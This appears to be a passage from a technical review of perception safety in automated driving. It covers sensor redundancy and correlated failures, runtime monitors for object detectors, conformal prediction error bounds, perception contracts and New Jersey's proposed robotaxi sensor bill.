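Much of the cost comes from labelling, because somebody has to establish what was really on the road. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk et al., 2019) examines whether redundant sensors can replace these labels. The sensors observe the same scenes, so their disagreements carry information about their errors.

A simple version with three channels shows how this works. If errors are rare and independent, channels 1 and 2 disagree about a share $d_{12}$ of the objects that is almost exactly the sum of their error rates, $p_1 + p_2$. The other two pairs supply two more equations, and solving them gives

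$$p_1 = \frac{d_{12} + d_{13} - d_{23}}{2}$$

A fleet could estimate all three error rates in this way from ordinary driving, without a single label.

Common-cause failures, however, produce no disagreement between channels. Suppose each channel misses one object in 10,000, and one in a hundred of those misses has a cause that affects all three channels. Every pair then disagrees on 1.98 objects in 10,000, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.99 in 10,000, which is almost exactly right for each channel. But all three miss the same object once in a million, rather than the once in a trillion expected if they failed independently, and the fleet data contain no sign of this. A statistical model can include a term for dependence, but its size has to be assumed or estimated from other data, such as a labelled sample.

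Recorded drives can reveal some joint misses. If both channels miss a stopped car at 80 m but detect it at 30 m, the recording shows that the car must have been there at 80 m. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using a stronger network, too slow to run in the car, to label recorded drives provisionally, after checking on a labelled sample how its disagreements relate to real errors. Both methods would find many shared failures with little manual labelling, but neither would find an object that every channel and the stronger network miss at every distance.

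### Different sensors or different networks

The evidence favours using different sensors, because giving the networks different views lowered the correlation between their failures far more than giving them different training images. A second network that uses the same camera also cannot recover a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image. It can still help detect random training errors, and its disagreement with the first network can signal uncertainty, but the shared camera makes it hard to justify multiplying the two networks' failure rates.

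Using different sensors is not enough to make the channels fail independently, though, because many of the remaining common causes are in the training data, labels, map and calibration. Developers who want credit for independence would have to separate these as well, for instance by labelling lidar data without the camera images and calibrating each channel against its own reference. Weather and hidden objects would still affect both channels. The most defensible calculation treats joint failure as a hypothesis with its own measured rate, as in the example of the outdated map, and assumes only as much independence as the test data support.

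The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would establish a three-year pilot programme for driverless cars and require each car to have a camera system and two other distinct types of sensor. If the cameras failed, the other sensors would have to detect and track obstacles well enough for the car to avoid them while coming to a safe stop. A bill in the New York State Senate contains very similar wording.

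The New Jersey bill is not yet law. According to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*, the Senate Transportation Committee adopted the current text on 11 May 2026 and sent it to the Budget and Appropriations Committee, where it remains. LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026) shows that the companion bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 1 June.

DeMattia reports in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* that Andrew Zwicker, the physicist and state senator who sponsors New Jersey bill S. 1677, considers the evidence for a single type of sensor insufficient. DeMattia adds that snow, mud or insects can cover a camera completely. Tesla, whose cars use cameras to drive, objects in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* that the bill would shut it out of the state instead of judging safety by results.

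Tesla is right that counting sensor types does not measure safety. A camera system with a very low failure rate could outperform three poor sensors, and the correlation between channels matters as much as their number. But judging by results requires proving that a single channel has a very low failure rate, which is the test that takes the most data. The bill offers reasonable protection against failures that affect only the cameras, such as mud on the lens, but it sets no limit on how often the other two sensors may miss the same obstacle as the cameras.

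## Missed, false and misclassified objects

RAIM needs a known list of expected measurements. A satellite receiver can calculate from orbit data which signals should arrive, but a car has no comparable data on pedestrians, so the number of positions it has to estimate is unknown. Each pedestrian adds at least two unknown coordinates, and a detection by one sensor provides just enough numbers to determine them, leaving none to check the result. If the detector misses a pedestrian, $z$ has no entry for that person, and the residual is the same as if the person were not there.

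### Existence, class and position

An object detector makes an error of existence when it misses a real object or reports one that is not there (a "ghost"). It makes a class error when it detects a motorcycle but labels it a car. It can also detect and classify an object correctly but put the box in the wrong place. For one real object, the probability of an unnoticed error is at most

$$P(\text{missed, no alarm}) + P(\text{wrong class, no alarm}) + P(\text{position error} > PL,\ \text{no alarm} \mid \text{detected})$$

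A protection level $PL$ affects only the last term. If the detector misses one object in 1,000 without a warning, lowering the last term from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ reduces the total by only about 1%. Conformal boxes, which bound an object's edges without assuming a Gaussian, have the same limitation because they also need a detected object. Ghosts, which correspond to no real object, need a separate budget for unnecessary braking.

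Reacting to every object as if it belonged to the most demanding class would make class errors harmless, but it would also make the car much less usable, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor cannot distinguish them, so a car relying on one would have to stop for both. Some objects also have no correct class, such as a dog on the road when the network has no class for dogs.

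Whether an object counts as misplaced or missed depends on a convention, which differs between papers. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) counts an object as missed if the detector reports nothing of the same class within 3 m of it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) counts an object as detected only if the real and predicted boxes share at least half of the area they cover together. A predicted box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) accepts any overlap. The three papers' miss rates are therefore not comparable.

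### Comparing the detections of several sensors

If two sensors produce separate lists of objects, a monitor can use disagreement between the lists instead of the residual. The monitor in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) receives one list from a camera network and one from a lidar network, with the class, size, distance, time and confidence of each object. It calculates a region of interest in the direction of travel from inputs including the car's speed, steering angle and dimensions. It ignores objects outside this region and marks the lists as invalid if the remaining objects differ between them by more than set thresholds. Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory and evaluated it qualitatively, without error rates.

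An object that both networks miss raises no alarm, and how often this happens depends on the correlation between the sensors' failures. A miss by only one network can also go undetected, depending on how the monitor matches the networks' object lists. Two detectors never place an object at exactly the same point, so the monitor needs a matching tolerance $\theta$. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses 2.5 m and compares the lists every 0.3 s.

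To see what the tolerance does, assume that the camera and the lidar each have a Gaussian position error along the road with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of $s = 0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ m. Let the monitor accept a lidar detection if the camera reports any object within $\theta$ of it. When both sensors detect a lone pedestrian, the probability of a false alarm is

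$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 2\,Q\!\left(\frac{\theta}{s}\right)$$

If the camera misses the pedestrian, the monitor should raise an alarm, but it does not if the camera reports somebody else within $\theta$. With other pedestrians scattered at random along the pavement, one every 20 m on average, this happens with probability

$$P(\text{miss passes}) = 1 - e^{-2\theta/20\text{ m}}$$

If the camera instead places the pedestrian 3 m from the true position, the error passes with a probability of about $Q\big((3\text{ m} - \theta)/s\big)$. With one pedestrian always in view, and errors that are independent from one comparison to the next, the results are:

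| Tolerance | Average time between false alarms | Missed pedestrian passes | 3 m position error passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 2 seconds | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 m | 9 seconds | 14% | 2% |
| 2.5 m | 12 minutes | 22% | 24% |
| 3.5 m | 110 hours | 30% | 76% |

No tolerance in the table is satisfactory. Pairing the objects one to one prevents most of the errors in the third column, because the camera's detection of the neighbour is already paired with the lidar's detection of it. One-to-one pairing does not improve the last column.

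Another option is to keep the tolerance at 1.5 m and wait for four alarms in a row. Random noise would then cause a false alarm only about once in a million sequences, but the warning would come 0.9 s later. That delay would use nearly all of the one-second time to alert that Saleh and colleagues report for vulnerable road users. A network's position errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so the actual reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

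### Which detector is wrong

When two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) addresses this problem with graph theory that computer scientists developed in the 1960s for processors that test one another. A 2022 paper extends the method and tests it in a driving simulator.

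The graph has one node for each way a module or its output can fail and one for each consistency test. A line joins each test to the failures that can affect it. The graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable if, whenever at most $\kappa$ failures are active, the test results identify them exactly. When each test compares two of $N$ possible failures, $\kappa$ can be at most $(N-1)/2$, and every failure must be subject to at least $\kappa$ tests. There must also be enough tests between different groups of failures.

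Comparing two detectors cannot show which one is faulty, but comparing three in pairs can identify a single faulty detector. If only the camera misses a pedestrian, it disagrees with the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. The same pattern of disagreement appears if the camera is right and the other two both report a nonexistent object in the same place. RAIM's residual test has the same ambiguity.

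Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Its camera, lidar and radar modules each produce a list of objects, and a fusion module merges them into a fourth list. For each of the six pairs of lists, one test compares the number of objects, another their positions and another their classes, which makes 18 tests. The graph contains 16 possible failures, one for each of the four modules and three for each list. How many of these can be active at once without ambiguity depends on how reliable the tests are:

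| Behaviour of a test when there is a fault | Failures it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Always fails | 5 |
| May pass if both compared lists are faulty | 3 |
| May pass whenever there is a fault | 0 |

The formula printed for the middle case has "pass" and "fail" the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.

A failure in a list also counts as a failure of the module that produced it, so one faulty detector accounts for at least two failures and two faulty detectors for at least four. A limit of three failures therefore covers only one faulty module, and a limit of five covers no more than two.

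The last row is also the most realistic for the test that looks for missed objects, because that test compares only the number of objects in each list. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost elsewhere, the two errors cancel and the test passes. The position test would probably fail, since it would pair the lidar's pedestrian with the distant ghost, but the monitor would report a misplaced object instead of a missed one.

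The fused list is not independent of the other three lists either. If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the fused list may well omit the pedestrian too. The radar's list then differs from all the others. One of the paper's algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests, and in this case it would blame only the radar, the one sensor that is right. A car that then ignored the radar would drive on towards the pedestrian. The safer response to such an alarm is to slow down for the radar's object until another measurement confirms it or rules it out.

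### Results in the driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo through ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They collected 1,650 sets of test results and kept 165 for the final evaluation. Besides the smallest-set algorithm, they tried a probabilistic model that learns how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, and several neural networks. They compared these with a simple rule that treats everything involved in a failed test as faulty.

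| Method | Accuracy in identifying each failure | Accuracy in detecting that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Simple rule | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic model is the best at identifying failures, but it is worse at raising an alarm because it sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. The simple rule is better for stopping the car. Identification is more useful to engineers who later look for the cause.

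Accuracy also overstates how well the monitor detects failures, because most failures are absent most of the time. The probabilistic model reached 96.7% accuracy on the object lists, but it found only about 67% of the failures that occurred, and about 85% of the failures it reported were real.

The paper also gives a bound on the expected number of mistakes per set of test results. With $W$ independent samples and a confidence of $1-\delta$, that number exceeds the observed average by at most

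$$N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2W}}$$

With 16 possible failures per set, 165 samples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.7 mistakes per set. Reducing that margin to one mistake per 1,000 sets would take about 470 million independent samples, so the bound is of little use for assessing rare, dangerous errors.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera missed it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 s before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 s to stop. But as the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so all the tests passed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still in front of the car. In ten runs with different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 s before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

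### Consistency over time

In the deer scenario, the alarm would have stayed on if the monitor had kept track of the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest closing this gap with prediction. Once any sensor has detected an object, the monitor can predict where it should be next and raise an alarm if it disappears while it should still be in view.

Their own tests over time compare successive object lists, usually less than 30 ms apart. They predict each object's position from its estimated speed, or from an average speed for its class with a wider tolerance, and then check numbers, positions and classes as before. Such a test can catch class errors. For example, a rule from earlier work requires that if the detector gives an object a probability above 0.7 of being a cyclist, that probability must stay above 0.6 for the next five frames.

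Adding these tests raised the probabilistic model's overall accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%. The larger benefit was fewer false alarms. For the most precise method, the share of reported object-list failures that were real rose from about 90% to 97%.

Checks that compare detections over time can miss errors that stay the same from frame to frame. If a detector never reports a pedestrian, there is no disappearance to flag, and if it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in every frame, the label never changes. A ghost object caused by a steady reflection also looks like a real, stationary object. These checks therefore work best against detections that flicker, and finding an object the detector never reports requires evidence that does not depend on the detector.

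### Free space and occupied space

A lidar beam that hits a pedestrian returns a distance even if the detection network outputs nothing. A monitor from Buerkle and colleagues at Intel uses these returns to check the detector's object list. It divides the surroundings into a grid, marks each cell where the lidar has hit an obstacle, and compares the marked cells with the list. An occupied cell with no listed object indicates a miss, and a listed object in a free area indicates a false detection. The grid doesn't record classes, so the check doesn't catch a pedestrian labelled as a car.

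The difficult step is removing returns from the road surface without removing obstacles. The monitor follows the returns upwards from the lowest beam, treating them as road as long as the slope between neighbouring points stays below 5°. It then scores each point between 0 and 1, giving high scores to points that are well above the road but low enough for the car to hit. A lidar network and a camera network help decide whether to keep points that score between 0.5 and 0.9, so they can add obstacles. Points that score above 0.9 always stay, so the networks cannot remove a clearly visible obstacle.

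Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from the public Lyft dataset, using PointPillars, a common lidar network, as the detector. They counted 3,046 objects on the road in a zone extending 36 m ahead and 8.5 m to the side. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a one-second delay can stop within 36 m from about 56 km/h, so the zone suits city streets but not motorways.

| System | Missed objects | False alarms |
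|---|---|---|
| Detector, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Detector, confidence threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Detector, confidence threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| Height filter alone, normal setting | 15 | 41 |
| Height filter alone, most sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| **Complete monitor** | **4** | **59** |
| Detector at 0.5 with complete monitor | 4 | 62 |

Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles the false alarms but recovers only two more objects. The monitor does much better, and the four objects it missed were all largely hidden behind other cars. If those four are excluded, it missed none of the remaining 3,042 objects, which supports a miss rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This is good evidence for a monitor of this kind, but the bound is still far from the rates that RAIM handles.

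The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 2%, which is the share of the monitor's detections that were false (59 of 3,101). Readers cannot convert this to a rate per frame or per hour without the number of frames. Some false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind a car on a wet road, and bushes that an inaccurate map placed on the road. Spray could trigger the monitor repeatedly on a rainy drive, so the false-alarm rate would depend strongly on the weather. The test frames came from the same scenes as the training frames, which favours the networks but not the height filter.

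The detector and the monitor use the same lidar, so both miss an object that returns no laser light. The monitor also removes every point with a score of 0.5 or less, which can remove flat debris along with the road surface. Buerkle and colleagues checked the dataset's labels and found at least three lidar returns on more than 99.8% of the relevant objects. This result is reassuring only if the annotators would have noticed an object without lidar returns. A pedestrian behind a parked van is outside the method's scope because the monitor's grid covers only what the beams reach. The planner has to treat the space behind the van as unknown rather than free.

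### Monitors that read a network's activations

A monitor can look for signs of error inside the detector instead of collecting more evidence about the road. A detection network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, before it outputs any boxes. A smaller network can learn which activations tend to accompany missed objects. *LFA* (2026), a monitor for camera detectors, labels a training frame as faulty if the detector missed even one object, because an average score for the frame can hide a single miss.

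Yatbaz and colleagues monitor CenterPoint, a lidar detector, in this way. For each channel of the chosen layers, the monitor calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum and 5th and 95th percentiles of the activations. A small network receives these values for the last four frames, which span 1.5 s, and outputs the probability that the detector has just missed an object in an area extending 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to each side. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability exceeds a threshold.

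In the test on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the detector missed at least one object in 918 of 6,019 frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor rated the frame with the miss as more likely to contain one 70% of the time, or 69% when its input was a single frame. Using the detector's own confidence gave 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A missed object may leave no confidence score, and Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with misses usually contain more objects, which raises the highest score in the frame.

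| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Other frames that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the most sensitive setting in the table, alarms are correct only slightly more often than if the monitor raised one in every frame, which would be correct 15% of the time. Even the least sensitive setting raises a false alarm about every two seconds at two frames per second. The alarm also does not show which object is missing or where to look for it. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, but the monitor could help select recordings for engineers to label.

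A reference outside the detector can improve predictions of missed objects. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor compares the activations of YOLOv8, a camera detector, with a representation of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabeled images. Two trained encoders convert the activations and the representation into vectors of 64 numbers each. If the angle between the vectors is large, the monitor rejects the image because the detector has probably missed a person.

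On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the detector found 64.3% of the people when the system used every image. When the system was set to reject 5% of the images that contain no misses, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images. Methods that only check whether an image is unfamiliar reached about 65%. Ferreira and colleagues argue more generally that an image's familiarity does not reliably indicate whether it is safe.

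The improvement shrank under new conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images that the monitor had accepted. Across six kinds of unfamiliar images, including drawings and tattoos, the share averaged 34.2%, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 85% for new domains as well. None of these were driving tests, but the weather result is the most relevant to roads.

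## Error bounds from calibration data

Unlike RAIM, conformal prediction does not assume a shape for the tails of the error distribution. It sets a bound from the errors that a trained network makes on held-out data, and the bound holds at a chosen rate for any error distribution, even if the network is poor. However, it needs a large amount of data to bound rare errors, and its guarantee holds only as long as new images resemble the held-out ones.

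### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is called "split" because it keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, describe it for any trained network. For a camera network that estimates a car's lateral position, it has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ calibration images that played no part in training, each with the true position.
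2. Give each image a score that grows with the network's mistake, such as the absolute error in metres.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let $q$ be the score in place $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new image, report the network's estimate with a bound of $\pm q$.

With 999 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 1%, $k$ is 990, so $q$ is the tenth largest error. If that error is 0.26 m, every new image gets a bound of 0.26 m. The formula uses $n+1$ instead of $n$ because the new image counts as one more member of the list.

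A different score, the error divided by the network's predicted standard deviation, makes the bound vary from image to image. The bound is then $q$ times the predicted standard deviation. With $q = 3$, an image with a predicted standard deviation of 0.05 m gets a bound of 0.15 m, and one with 0.20 m gets 0.60 m. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are useless, but the bounds are then unnecessarily large. An overbound also scales the predicted standard deviations, but it has to hold at every probability, while $q$ is correct only for the chosen $\alpha$.

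### Why the bound holds

The proof requires the $n$ calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the frames of a single video typically are not, as Yang and Pavone (2023) point out in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

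If the examples are exchangeable and the network is fixed, the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Assume that no two are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. The bound fails only if the new score is larger than $q$, the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which gives it a rank of at least $k+1$. There are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so

$$P(\text{bound fails}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

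because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Equal scores can only make failures rarer. Without ties, the failure probability is also above $\alpha - 1/(n+1)$, so the bound is hardly more cautious than necessary when $n$ is large.

### The cost of rare errors

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the formula asks for the score in place $n+1$ of a list with only $n$ entries. The calibration data then support no finite bound. A finite bound therefore needs

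$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

which is 99 examples for a miss rate of 1% and 9,999,999 for 10⁻⁷. With exactly that many examples, the bound is the largest error in the set, so a single badly labelled image could determine it. For the two-component pixel errors described earlier, where one error in 1,000 comes from a distribution ten times as wide, the bound would be about 40 pixels.

Ten million examples also prove less than they seem to. The probability in the proof covers the random choice of the calibration set as well as the new image, but engineers calibrate once and install the same $q$ in every car. For one calibration set of independent examples, Yang and Pavone give the distribution of the actual coverage as

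$$\text{Beta}(n+1-h,\ h), \qquad h = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

When conformal prediction is calibrated on 200 examples with a permitted miss rate of 10%, the actual coverage usually lies between 86% and 94%. With 9,999,999 examples and a target of 10⁻⁷, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the target and a 5% chance of exceeding three times the target. To claim a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30 million examples. Conformal prediction removes the Gaussian assumption, but it needs as many examples to bound rare errors as a direct test with no failures.

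### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee, like a calibration curve, is an average over all scenes, so a bound with a permitted miss rate of 1% can fail on every image of a condition that makes up 1% of the data. Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition the car can recognise, but each then needs its own examples, and rare conditions have the fewest.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. After the first snowfall, for example, new images differ systematically from the calibration images, so the proof no longer applies. This can't be detected from the output, which is also true of a network's own uncertainty estimates. Recalibration requires new labelled images but no retraining.

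If a fault check discards images that fail a residual test, the probability that an image passes the test and still breaks the bound remains at most $\alpha$. This joint probability is the one used to calculate integrity risk. Among the images that pass, however, the bound can fail at a rate as high as $\alpha$ divided by the fraction that pass. If a car relies on a network only in the one situation in ten that its monitor accepts, the bound may fail ten times as often in those situations as the calibration suggests.

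The remedy is to apply the same fixed check to the calibration images and calibrate only on those that pass. This can also tighten the bound. If 1% of the estimates are off by 5 m and the rest have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the bound for a miss rate of 0.5% is about 5 m. If a consistency check removes 90% of the 5 m errors, the bound for the remaining estimates is 0.29 m.

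### From keypoints to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone, at NVIDIA Research, use conformal prediction to bound the pose of an object. Their network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, which assigns a probability to every pixel. If $\mu_k$ is the most probable pixel for keypoint $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $y_k$ the true location, the score of an image is

$$s = \max_k\ p_k\,\|y_k - \mu_k\|$$

After calibration, each keypoint in a new image gets a circle of radius $q/p_k$ around $\mu_k$, so a sharper peak gives a smaller circle. A second version of the score produces ellipses instead.

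Each image's score is that of its worst keypoint, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every true keypoint lies in its circle. This does not require the keypoints to fail independently. If a network misplaces both corners at the far end of a runway, the image counts as one miss, and the calibration data include such images as often as they occur. RAIM would need a separate fault hypothesis, with its own prior probability, to cover both corners failing together.

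The next step is to collect every pose that would place all the object's known keypoints inside their circles. This set contains the true pose with the same probability as before. To get a single estimate, the program samples poses from the set and averages them. An optimisation then calculates an upper limit on the distance from this average to the farthest pose in the set, separately for position and rotation. Sometimes no pose fits all the circles, which means at least one circle missed its keypoint. An empty set therefore works as a fault alarm, much like a large residual.

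Yang and Pavone tested the method on 1,214 photographs of eight small objects on a table, 200 of which had also been used for calibration. This overlap slightly favours the method. The pose sets contained the true pose in about 90% of the images for a permitted miss rate of 10%, and in about 60% for a rate of 40%. Exchangeability was plausible because the photographers had taken at most one picture from each of many evenly spaced viewpoints, but a drive along a road does not produce images in this way.

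A bound can have high coverage and still be too loose to be useful. For an egg box, the average pose met the accuracy criterion in fewer than 0.2% of the images, yet the pose sets had about the same coverage as for the other objects. Some rotation bounds were 180°, which rules out no rotation at all. One misplaced keypoint raises the score of a whole calibration image. The usual remedy, weakening the influence of large errors, does not help, because applying any increasing function to the keypoint scores preserves their order and so leaves the circles unchanged.

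Computing the error limits took about eight seconds per image on a workstation, which is too slow for use while driving. A simpler optimisation takes about 0.1 seconds but gives looser limits.

### Margins around detected objects

For an object detector, the natural bound is a margin around each predicted box. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) enlarges the predicted boxes around railway signals until they meet a chosen success rate. In their follow-up, Andéol and colleagues used 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines. A box can be scored by the farthest distance the true box extends beyond any side of the predicted one. Adding $q$ pixels to every side then encloses the whole signal at the chosen rate. The margin can also be a percentage of the box's width and height, which gives distant signals smaller margins in pixels.

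The program must pair each labelled signal with a predicted box before it can calculate a score. Andéol and colleagues stress that the guarantee therefore covers only signals the network has detected.

The frames were at least five seconds apart, but frames from one video still share a camera and often the weather. For a train on a new line, whole lines are closer to exchangeable than single frames are. If each line counts as one example, 41 lines give a finite bound only for miss rates of 1 in 42 or higher.

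Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to the choice of which boxes to keep. They build on conformal risk control, which replaces the simple hit or miss with a loss between 0 and $B$, such as the share of objects missed in an image. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration image $i$ at setting $\lambda$, the method chooses the least cautious setting for which

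$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

Adding $B$ accounts for the worst possible loss on the new image, so the expected loss is at most $\alpha$. The 2025 method first sets the confidence threshold below which the system ignores a box, then uses the same calibration data to set the margin and the number of classes to list for each object. Its output might be an enlarged box labelled "pedestrian or cyclist", and a planner can prepare for the more demanding of the two.

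This is closer to what a car needs, but it has three limitations. The level $\alpha$ cannot be below $B/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing that misses are rare takes as much data as before. The loss must fall to zero at the most cautious setting. If a detector produces no box for a pedestrian at any confidence, no threshold can recover that person, and a loss that counts the miss never reaches zero. Finally, the guarantee covers only the average loss, so an expected loss of 1% could mean the system misses everybody in one image out of a hundred.

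### Bounds that vary with the vehicle's state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole run as one example, because successive frames are not exchangeable. If the score is the largest perception error in a run, a 95% bound holds at every frame in 95% of runs. But a single bound for the whole run is loose where perception is good, because it also has to cover places where perception is much worse, such as near a corner.

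Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible vehicle states into regions and calibrate each on the largest error that each run makes there. The permitted miss rates of the regions add up to the overall rate:

$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_M = \alpha$$

The probability that at least one regional bound fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. A search algorithm places the boundaries between regions so that the bounds are small where the vehicle spends most of its time. The search uses different runs from those that set the bounds, because using the same runs for both would invalidate the guarantee.

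Geng and colleagues then used the bounds in a reachability analysis, which calculates the set of states the vehicle could reach at each step, given any perception error within the bounds. If none of these sets touches a wall, the vehicle avoids the walls in at least 95% of runs. They compared their bounds with those of an earlier conformal method, which vary with time. One test used Mountain Car, a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill and finds its position by camera. The other used a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar.

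| Test and method | Total size of reachable sets | Runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by region | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, by region | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The reachable sets shrank by a fifth for Mountain Car but by less than 1% for the racing car. The regional bounds did achieve higher coverage for the racing car, and the analysis could verify a distance of 21 cm from the walls instead of 20 cm.

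Using separate regions also requires more data. If nine regions split a 5% miss rate equally, each region needs at least 179 runs, and with fewer its error bound is infinite. A miss rate of 10⁻⁷ would require at least ten million runs, not just that many images.

The guarantee applies only to the controller that produced the calibration runs, because another controller would take the vehicle through different states and give the network different views. Selecting the correct regional bound also requires the vehicle's true state, which is unknown during driving. The regional bounds are therefore suitable for verification before deployment but not as protection levels at run time.

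### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns a set of permitted network outputs to each true state of the vehicle. The network's output must always lie in this set, a condition called conformance, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe for every output in the set. If both conditions hold, the vehicle is safe, and nobody has to analyse the network's internals.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use such contracts while the car is driving. Because the car does not know its true state, they reverse the contract to find every state that could have produced the current output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the true state. For example, if the cameras estimate that the vehicle ahead is 30 m away but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35 m, the car drives as if the gap were 22 m.

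The correction was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but in only nine, all in clear weather, with ordinary detection networks. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe, lengthening those 33 drives by an average of 2.8%.

The proof assumes that the true state is always in the calculated set. Miao and colleagues obtain the set from a Bayesian neural network, which has random weights and so gives a range of answers when run repeatedly. On new data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to such misses. At ten estimates per second, that is almost one miss per second. Conformal calibration could set the miss rate in advance, for example at 1%, but it could not guarantee zero misses, which the proof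 requires.

The proof also assumes that an action safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a 22 m gap also brakes hard enough for a 30 m gap. The assumption fails for steering if risk is defined as distance from the lane centre, as in one of the paper's examples. A car near the left line has to steer right, but the same command would push a car near the right line out of its lane.

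### Controllers that plan for perception errors

A robust controller includes the error bound in its plan. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compresses each camera image to a few numbers that approximate a simple function of the vehicle's state. It then fits a smooth curve over the errors of this approximation, so that the error bound can be larger where the view is poor and smaller where it is good. The controller plans a route and its steering corrections together. If the errors stay under the curve and the vehicle model's own error bounds hold, the vehicle satisfies all its constraints.

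In one simulation, a car drove among parked cars while an overhead camera with a partly obscured view tracked its location. The robust planner chose a route around the obscured area, while a planner that assumed perfect observations drove through it. Over 750 runs, the robust controller violated a constraint in 1.6%, compared with 6.5% for the controller that assumed perfect observations.

The envelope comes from a fit that deliberately lets some errors exceed it to keep the curve smoother and tighter. With 50 calibration points, it covered 91.4% of the errors at 500 test states. With either 500 or 1,500 points, it covered 99%. A run has 30 steps, so at 99% coverage, 26% of runs would leave the envelope at least once if misses were independent. Far fewer runs violated a constraint, because the plan allows for the worst combination of errors and a single error outside the envelope rarely causes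 harm. The good safety record therefore reflects the controller's margins as well as the bound. Leeman and colleagues mention conformal prediction as an alternative that would provide a statistical guarantee.

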